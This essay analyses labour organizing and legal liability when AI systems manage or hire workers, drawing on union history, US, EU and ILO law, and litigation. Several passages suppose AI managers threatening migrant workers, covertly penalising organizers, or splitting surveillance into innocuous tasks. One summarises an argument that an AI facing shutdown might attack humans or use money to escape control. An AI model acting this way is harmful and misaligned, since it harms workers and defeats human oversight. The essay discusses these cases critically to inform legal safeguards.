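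If an AI employer sold necessities to its workers, they could set up a competing cooperative shop more easily than workers in a company camp could, because an online shop needs no land there. A cooperative could also replace the employer. Drivers in New York started their own ride-hailing service in 2021. Such services can pay drivers a larger share of each fare, but they need passengers as well as drivers, and passengers already have Uber on their phones. Workers can therefore build a cooperative more easily for tools they use, such as record-keeping or tax software, than for the marketplace that brings them customers.

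Many coal strikes ended because families ran out of food. Strike funds address that problem, but they take a long time to build. If members earn $800 a week and pay 2 percent in dues, each contributes $16 a week. If strike pay is $400 a week, each week on strike uses up 25 weeks of a member's dues, and a ten-week strike uses up almost five years' worth.

A union with members at many employers can manage this if only a few of them strike at once, so the staff of one small AI-run shop would have to join a larger union. They would also need to keep the fund out of the employer's reach. If the AI employer issued their bank cards, it might be able to watch the fund grow or freeze members' accounts when a strike began. Workers who rent from the employer would need more money, since the fund might also have to cover a $2,000 move.

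### Contractors who have no right to bargain

Many people who take orders from software are contractors, and American law gives them no general right to bargain together. They also lack federal minimum wage and workplace safety protection (Fong 2026, *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing*). Contractors who agree together to refuse work below a certain price may violate antitrust law. Congress exempted labor disputes from that law, but courts have not settled how far the exemption covers contractors.

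British Columbia solved the problem by making platform workers employees under a law it passed in 2023. About 1,000 Uber drivers in Victoria then unionized, and in April 2026 they won what Fong calls the first contract of its kind in North America. The agreement was due to cover about 1,000 more drivers in Kamloops and Kelowna by September, according to *Uber Union Expands to Kamloops and Kelowna* (Phan Nay, 2026).

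Massachusetts, California and Illinois have instead let ride-hailing drivers bargain collectively while they remain contractors. By the campaigns' own counts, these laws cover 70,000 drivers in Massachusetts, 800,000 in California and 100,000 in Illinois. California's labor board recognized a drivers' union on September 9, 2026, and the union planned to survey drivers before bargaining (Leathley, *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official*, 2026). In Massachusetts, thousands of drivers rallied in November while their union negotiated its first contract (CBS News, *Massachusetts Uber and Lyft drivers demand better pay, protections*, 2026).

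The American laws cover far more people, but the Canadian drivers already have a contract. Fong asks whether unions that accept contractor status are helping to legitimize Uber's business model. The concern is reasonable, because drivers without a legal minimum wage start bargaining from a weaker position. California lawmakers passed their law in a deal with the companies that also cut the insurance the companies must provide for passengers and drivers hit by underinsured motorists.

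Still, a driver in California who waited for employee status might wait a long time. Voters there approved a ballot measure in 2020 that keeps drivers contractors, after companies spent more than $200 million promoting it. Bargaining now could at least win a fixed pay formula or a hearing before the app closes a driver's account.

None of these state laws would help someone who runs errands for AI agents on RentAHuman. Each agent may hire a person for an hour and never return, so there is no lasting employer to bargain with. But the platform is the same from job to job, and it sets the rules on payment and ratings. A law for these workers would have to make the platform bargain, even if it never hires anyone.

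### Organizing people who never meet

Miners worked, drank and worshipped together, and companies had to hire guards to keep organizers away from them. People who work through an app may never learn one another's names. An AI manager could separate workers further by scheduling friends on different shifts, even if it did so only to reduce chatting.

Working apart has not stopped drivers from organizing. Buhl (2026), in *California rideshare drivers join counterparts in unionization push*, reports that low pay, rising gas prices and lack of transparency about pay drove the California campaign. Drivers can meet in airport parking lots and online groups, and when an app treats them all badly, they have shared complaints to discuss. Personalized pay may make organizing harder, because workers who each get a different rate have to compare their pay before they know that they share a complaint.

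The law can help by requiring employers to give unions a list of workers. American employers must hand over employees' names and contact details before a union election. An app has a record of everyone it pays, so it could supply this list in seconds. Without the list, a union might still be looking for workers after half of them had left.

The same records could help an employer find the organizers. Coal companies paid detectives to join the union and report on it. By 2020 the grocery chain Whole Foods, which Amazon owns, was scoring its stores by their risk of unionizing, using data that included employee turnover and the distance to the nearest union office. An AI that reads work messages could score individual workers.

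Such scores would also be wrong about many people. Suppose 20 of 1,000 workers are organizing, and the software detects 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag 18 organizers and 49 others, so almost three-quarters of the people flagged would not be organizing. If the employer gave all 67 worse shifts, the other workers would learn to avoid anything that looked suspicious, including conversations about pay.

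American law forbids employers to spy on employees' union activity or punish them for it. But an AI might treat organizers badly without identifying them as organizers. A system that predicts which workers will cause extra costs could link messaging many coworkers to higher costs, and then offer the people who do it fewer hours. Workers would need the system's records to prove this, and contractors generally lack the legal protection.

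Unions have started to bargain over such software. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* reports that some have won limits on surveillance and protection against losing jobs to AI. A contract can forbid the employer to use messages to assess workers and can let the union inspect the system. These demands are realistic once a union exists, but they can't protect people who are still trying to form one.

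### Unions run by the employer

After a massacre of strikers' families in Colorado in 1914, the Rockefellers' coal company there created a plan under which miners elected representatives to meet with managers. The company paid for the plan and kept the final say. Other employers copied it, often to keep out independent unions. The Wagner Act banned employers from dominating or financing a union.

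An AI employer could offer something similar at almost no cost. A friendly chatbot could collect complaints, explain what the business can afford and announce a compromise. Workers might like it, and some of the compromises might be good. But the chatbot would have information about how little each worker would accept, and the employer could change the chatbot's instructions at any time.

The ban would probably not cover a chatbot that only receives individual complaints, because the law applies to organizations in which employees take part. The ban would be more likely to apply if elected workers used the chatbot to exchange proposals about pay with the employer.

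The ban has a drawback for workers without a union, because it can stop an American employer from setting up the kind of elected council common in Germany. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites an experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers about new technology improved their jobs without giving up the gains in productivity. However, German councils have legal rights that an employer's chatbot would not have.

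Even real consultation can come too late. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before it is installed, and that unions should bargain over whether to introduce it and how to design it. Bargaining would be much harder once a pay system had collected data showing what each worker will accept.

An independent union could make a similar mistake if its AI adviser came from the same company as the AI employer. That company might see the union's lowest acceptable offer before the talks began. The union could avoid this by using another supplier or running a model on its own computers.

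## Who is responsible in law when the boss is an AI

Workers who win a union contract or a claim for unpaid wages have to enforce it against somebody. A court can't jail an AI, and an AI legally has no money to seize. There is usually a company or a person behind it, and existing law can hold them liable. It is often harder to prove that anyone intended the harm, and hardest to collect the money.

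### How courts find an employer

The Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal minimum wage law, defines an employer to include "any person" who acts in an employer's interest toward an employee. It lists individuals, partnerships and corporations as persons, but not software. Under the Act, employing someone includes "suffering or permitting" them to work. The phrase comes from child labor laws aimed at factory owners who let middlemen bring in children. An owner who lets an AI bring workers into a shop is in a similar position, even if the owner has never met the workers.

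Some statutes barely define "employee", so courts ask who has the right to control how the work is done. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains that this right counts even if the employer rarely or never uses it. An owner who can overrule an AI manager therefore doesn't escape responsibility by not intervening.

California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the business proves that it doesn't control the work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker has an independent trade in the same kind of work.

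A worker can also have two employers at once. If a staffing agency pays a cleaner and a hotel directs the work, a court may treat both as employers and hold each liable for all the unpaid wages. If the agency then goes bankrupt owing the cleaner $3,000, the cleaner can collect the full amount from the hotel.

A company is also legally responsible for its tools. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. In 2024 the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own mistakes. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$650 in damages.

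Courts have applied the same idea to software that manages workers. Deliveroo's system in Italy cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. A court in Bologna ruled this unlawful in 2020, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Connecticut has put part of the principle into a statute. Its 2026 law stops employers from defending themselves against discrimination claims by saying they relied on automated decisions, the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026) reports.

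### An AI that manages a company's employees

Andon Labs employs the staff of Andon Market, so it owes their wages whatever Luna does. Luna's promises would probably bind the company too. If Luna offered someone $25 an hour, the company would probably have to pay that rate for any hours worked before it withdrew the offer, because it had put Luna in charge of hiring.

Collecting money owed by an AI-run employer is no harder than collecting it from any other employer of the same size, but proving intent can be harder. Suppose payroll software leaves a worker $20 a week short of the minimum wage for three years. Under federal law the worker can normally recover the last two years' shortfall, $2,080, and usually the same amount again in damages. If the worker proves that the employer knew it was breaking the law, or recklessly ignored the possibility, the worker can also claim for the third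 year, which raises the total from $4,160 to $6,240.

To show that a company knew its pay was too low, a lawyer would normally look in managers' emails. If the only manager is an AI, the evidence might be a note in its logs that no person ever read. No court seems to have decided whether such a note means the company knew.

### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California has passed a law to keep a person involved when software disciplines or fires an employee. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first version in October 2025, partly because of what he called "unfocused notification requirements", according to HR Dive. He signed a narrower one, SB 947, on September 30, 2026. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they sought.

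The Act takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies mainly on one, a human must corroborate the decision. The employer must then give the employee a written notice that names a person to contact, and the employee can ask for a description of the data the system used.

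The human reviewer may use the same data as the software. If a faulty clock caused the system to record a worker as late, a reviewer who looks only at those records will confirm the mistake. The Act also doesn't require training for the reviewer. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, warns that a cursory review can become an escape clause in laws of this kind.

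The penalty is $500 per violation. A five-minute review by someone who earns $30 an hour costs $2.50, so it is worth doing if the chance of a penalty is more than 0.5 percent. A two-hour investigation costs $60, so the chance would have to be more than 12 percent. The penalty alone therefore gives employers a reason to review each dismissal briefly but not to investigate it, although prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

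Lawmakers weakened the bill before they passed it. It once covered "workers", including people whose accounts a platform had deactivated, and let them sue for damages, according to the drafts summarized in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The final Act covers employees and leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Employees might still be able to sue under a separate California law that lets them seek some labor penalties on the state's behalf.

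The Act has two strengths. Once someone shows that an employer used software to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it complied or did not mainly rely on the software. The Act also forbids employers from using such software to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then acting against those workers. This would cover an employer that scored its staff on how likely they were to organize, then gave worse shifts to those who scored highest.

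The Act would not have saved the job of the worker whom Luna fired. People at Andon Labs reviewed the lateness record and carried out the dismissal, so to comply, the company would probably have had to add only the written notice. The Act also sets no general limit on how software decides pay. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which take effect on January 1, 2027, do cover pay, but they rely largely on notices and rights to information.

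### Suing the company that made the software

An employer often buys its hiring or payroll software from another company, which may have more money than the employer and may have caused the problem. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination.

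The federal ban on employment discrimination covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 the judge let Mobley's case continue on the theory that Workday was such an agent, because its software recommended some candidates and rejected others. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on unequal results, which don't require proof of intent.

In May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants to join the age discrimination claim. Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period. In June 2026 she held that California's discrimination law might protect applicants for jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools in California. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

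Workday can object that it is not its customers' agent, because an agent acts under someone else's control and those customers can't see how the software reaches its decisions. Chang replies that customers keep enough control because they can cancel the contract, change the settings or overrule a rejection. On this view, a company that only supplied a database of applicants would not be liable. The distinction between helping to decide and supplying a tool is sensible, but it is hard to apply to a general-purpose model like the one behind Luna, because Anthropic built the model and Andon Labs told it to hire people.

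Even if Mobley wins, his case will not help workers who are underpaid because of software. According to Das Acevedo (2026) in *AI at Work*, Elizabeth Tippett's *The HR Software Loophole* (2026) examines why software vendors almost never pay for such harm. Courts rarely treat vendors as employers under federal wage law, even though the law defines "employer" broadly.

Suppose a vendor's error costs 1,000 workers $300 each, and their employer has to pay $600,000 including damages. Federal law generally doesn't let the employer make the vendor pay part of that. The employer can sue for breach of contract, but many contracts cap the vendor's liability, perhaps at one year's fees, which might be $50,000. A negligence claim usually fails because the loss is purely financial. If the employer goes bankrupt and the workers sue the vendor themselves, their negligence claim faces the same obstacle,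 and they have no contract with the vendor to sue under.

Tippett proposes letting employers recover from the vendor part of what they pay. The U.S. Supreme Court would have to reconsider *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union*, a 1981 decision in which it refused employers this right under two discrimination laws. The change would give vendors a reason to fix their software for every customer. But an employer could recover money only after it had paid, so workers whose employer had gone bankrupt would need their own right to sue the vendor.

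### An AI that hires through a platform

In February 2026 an AI agent on RentAHuman advertised for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to its user, David, at the door of a club in Barcelona (advertisement quoted in Krook, 2026, *The AI Criminal Mastermind*). Whoever accepted the job could fairly easily have named the other party to the contract. In other cases the worker may know only the agent's username.

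American contract law addressed part of this problem long before AI agents. Almost every state has adopted a uniform law under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed it, and the contract binds the person who used the software. Of the three candidates JURIST names, this law suggests that the person or company that put the agent to work is responsible, not the developer who built it. The platform would be liable only if it had made its own promises or controlled the work.

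A contract for a $10 errand entitles the worker to $10 but not to compensation for an injury. In *AI is hiring*, Mixon (2026) asks who the employer is if a worker breaks an ankle while photographing equipment in a warehouse for an AI agent. If the worker counts as an employee of the company behind the agent, that company's workers' compensation insurance should pay for treatment. If not, the worker probably has to prove that the warehouse or the company was careless.

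JURIST argues that a worker who gets exact instructions from an algorithm looks more like an employee. But a freelance photographer may also get exact instructions about what to photograph and when. The argument is stronger if an AI agent directs every step, or if a company's AI agents use the same people every day.

Courts have disagreed even about Uber drivers, who have a much longer relationship with one company. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that they were entitled to the minimum wage. An Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January 2026. France's highest court reversed its position in 2025 after Uber changed its app.

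Small sums are hard to recover even when liability is clear. A worker who is owed $10 won't pay a court fee of about $30 and lose a morning's work to recover it. If an agent cheated 1,000 people, it would keep $10,000, which might interest a lawyer or a regulator. A platform can protect workers much more cheaply by collecting the money before the errand starts.

### The EU directive and the ILO convention

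The European Union's platform work directive makes it easier for platform workers to prove that they are employees. If the facts show that a platform controls the work, the law must presume that the worker is its employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive also allows only a human to suspend or dismiss a worker. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and the European Commission estimates that companies wrongly treat one in five of them as self-employed.

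Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had put the directive into national law by the December 2, 2026 deadline (Haász 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Some other countries, including Sweden and Bulgaria, have adopted parts of it. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that unions fear some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing labor law.

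Workers in the other 23 countries generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. They can ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with it, and in some cases can sue their government for the loss. The EU's Court of Justice can also fine the governments. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for passing a whistleblower law late.

Older laws already cover some of the same conduct. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. The Netherlands is not one of the four countries that met the deadline, so the fine did not depend on the new rules. By comparison, the penalty under California's Act is $500.

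Employee status is worth less if the employer has no money. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) discusses the problem of German food delivery platforms using subcontractors to supply their riders. The Bundesrat, Germany's upper house, has suggested requiring platforms to employ riders directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher support the idea. The same rule would stop the company behind an AI employer from hiring through a series of small firms that close whenever workers sue.

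The directive might not cover RentAHuman, because it applies to platforms that organize work and RentAHuman could argue that it only introduces agents to workers. The International Labour Organization's new Convention 193, the *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026* (2026), is broader and also covers a platform that "facilitates" work with automated decision-making systems. But the platform must be a legal or natural person, so the duties would fall on the company that runs the marketplace, not on the agents that use it.

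Governments, employers and workers adopted the ILO's convention on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The convention provides for written explanations and human review of automated decisions. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (193)* discusses how it treats companies that use contracts or a choice of foreign courts to avoid their duties. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after two countries ratify them, so workers can't rely on this one yet.

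### A company with no people in charge

In *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* (1986), the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that gradually replaced its workers with machines and its managers with computers. It then bought back all its own shares, so it had no owners either. He argued that this "personless corporation" could keep its legal status and that outsiders would hardly notice the change.

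Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, proposed a more practical version in 2014. A founder sets up a limited liability company and signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever certain software decides. The founder then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. Under many state laws, such a company dissolves after 90 days or so, but Bayern argued that the agreement could get around this, or that two companies could own each other. Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, replied that courts would not read the statutes that way.

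No American state has clearly approved a company with no people. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but not a limited liability company's managers. Since 2021, Wyoming has let some companies be managed partly by software. People can already own a company without ever looking at what its AI does, and for a worker, such a company may be little different from Dan-Cohen's company with no people.

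Such a company can still be an employer, because a corporation or limited liability company is a legal person even if nobody is running it. It must have a registered agent to receive legal papers. A worker could sue it for unpaid wages and win by default if no one answered.

Collecting the money could be much harder. Suppose the company owes its staff $40,000, but its AI spends almost all the company's income on computing each night and keeps only $5,000 in the bank. The workers would get at most 12.5 cents on the dollar. At an ordinary small business, they might also seek the money from the people who ran it, since federal wage law can make a manager with real control personally liable. New York also makes the ten largest shareholders of many private corporations liable for unpaid wages. Neither rule would help workers at a company with no managers or shareholders.

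California's No Robo Bosses Act would bar a company whose boss is an AI from dismissing an employee on the AI's decision alone, so the company would need a human to check the decision. Nothing in the Act seems to stop the AI from hiring someone for five minutes to do it.

A state could also dissolve the company, using the same kind of power over corporations that Illinois used against Pullman. But the AI could set up another company elsewhere. The law professor Lynn LoPucki warned in 2018 that states and countries compete for company registrations, so an AI could register wherever it would face the least scrutiny.

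### An account nobody admits to owning

An agent could also pay people without any company behind it. Someone might set it up with an anonymous account and let it run, or lose track of it. The person who uses the agent would still be liable for what it owes, but a worker would have to find that person first.

The payment method largely determines whether a court can identify the person behind an agent. An agent that pays by card needs a card in someone's name, and a court can order the card company to reveal that name. Krook describes RentAHuman as relying on cryptocurrency, but the JURIST article reports that its payment page used ordinary cards and bank transfers. If that is how most agents there pay, few of their users are anonymous to a court, even if they are anonymous to the worker.

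Cryptocurrency is harder to seize. An exchange that converts it to dollars usually knows its customers, and the issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze coins. Neither helps if the agent holds bitcoin under a private key that nobody else has. In 2022 a New York court let a plaintiff serve legal papers on an unknown defendant by sending a digital token to the defendant's wallet. That solved the problem of giving notice, but a judge still can't move coins out of a wallet without the private key.

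Tracing the owner also costs more than most workers can recover. If getting the records takes $2,000 in legal fees, a worker owed $300 in wages would need at least six others with the same claim to cover the fees. They would have to act quickly too, since a federal minimum wage claim normally expires after two years.

Under maritime law, a sailor with unpaid wages can have the ship arrested and sold without finding its owner, because the wage claim is attached to the ship itself. A legislature could similarly attach wage claims to an agent's account, so that workers could collect from it while a court looked for the owner. This would work with a bank account or a stablecoin, but not with bitcoin that only the agent could move.

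### Crimes that nobody intended

Many of the strongest penalties in labor law require proof of a guilty mind. Suppose an owner tells an AI manager to halve the number of people who quit, and the AI tells migrant workers that the police will arrest them if they leave. A human manager who knowingly made this threat could go to prison under the forced-labor law. The AI has no guilty mind in law, and the owner may not have known about the threat.

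An AI can also split a crime among several people. JURIST gives the example of an agent that pays one person to note when someone leaves a building, another to photograph an address and a third to record which car is parked outside. Together they are carrying out surveillance, though each task is harmless on its own. The law usually treats people who unknowingly carry out part of a crime as innocent and blames whoever directed them. A user who asked for the surveillance is guilty, but there may be nobody to convict if the user asked for something lawful and the agent devised the plan.

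Krook calls this a responsibility gap and proposes holding users liable, without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge, and making it a crime for them to knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards. Developers would face similar strict liability for public harm and systemic risks. Strict liability can punish careful people, which is a good reason not to imprison anyone under it. It is a weaker reason against fines, since the company that profits from an agent can usually prevent harm more easily than its workers can.

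The federal forced-labor law also covers anyone who knowingly profits from such a scheme in reckless disregard of what is happening, which can include owners who ignore warnings. An innocent owner could therefore become guilty if the threats continued after a worker complained to them. A complaint made only to the AI might not have this effect, so workers need a way to complain to a person.

### Laws against AI personhood

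Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI and, in most cases, to animals, rivers and other parts of nature. These laws prevent a company from arguing that its AI is the employer and therefore owes the wages. Few courts would have accepted that argument anyway. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar one in 2024, when Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

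They do not affect the personless company, because the company itself is the legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's manager or director, and by making a system's owner or user responsible for any harm it causes.

### Ban it, let workers sue it, or insure it

Supporters of a ban like Ohio's want the people who profit from an AI to remain responsible for it. They also worry that an AI with its own money could hire people to help it escape human control. A ban on AI managers would block Bayern's route if states enforced it, but it might also require Andon Market to have a human manager.

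A ban on contracts with an AI could hurt workers if it made those contracts void. Someone who had already worked a week might then have no contract under which to claim the pay. The British Truck Act of 1831 avoided this problem by letting workers who had been paid in goods keep the goods and still sue for money wages. A ban on AI contracts should likewise let the worker enforce the contract against whoever used the AI.

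*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, argues for the opposite. It proposes letting sufficiently advanced AIs own property, make contracts and bring lawsuits, mainly for the sake of safety. An AI with its own goals and no rights might expect humans to shut it down or change it, which gives it a reason to attack them first. Suppose it could gain 30 by seizing what it wants, or 10 a year by trading with people. If it expects trade to last more than three years, it does better to trade, but only if courts will protect what it earns.

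Workers could benefit because an AI with property could pay them damages, and the risk of losing that property might deter a profit-seeking agent from cheating them. But Salib and Goldstein are concerned with systems much more independent than Luna. The owner of a shop agent could leave $100 in its account, take out the profits and tell unpaid workers to sue the agent. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised a similar objection in 2017, when the European Parliament was considering a legal status for robots. The danger would be smaller if the owner were liable too, but then the AI's liability would add little when the owner could pay.

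A legislature could instead forbid an AI to hire anyone until a named person or company had accepted the duties of legal employer and shown that it could pay. Several American states already require something similar of farm labor contractors, who often have few assets. California makes them post a bond of $25,000 to $75,000, depending on payroll, and workers can collect unpaid wages from it.

For an AI employer with ten workers who each earn $800 a week, a bond covering four weeks' pay would be $32,000. At a premium of 3 percent a year, it would cost $960 a year, or less than $2 a week per worker. An insurer might charge a new company run by software 10 percent, which is still only about $6 a week per worker. The insurer would also have a reason to check whether the AI was paying people, since it would have to cover the shortfall.

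An AI's owner could pay someone with no money or authority $200 a month to be the named employer and take the blame. Khan cites the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for such a person, the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The law would therefore have to keep the owner liable too, and require that the named person can stop the AI and see its records.

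Insurance can't help workers whose employer never bought it. In Germany, a fund financed by a levy on employers pays workers up to three months' wages if their employer becomes insolvent. A similar fund for people hired by AI could collect a small charge on each payment through a platform. It could pay a worker first and then look for whoever owned the AI's account. By handling a thousand claims together, it could do this at a far lower cost per claim than a worker acting alone.
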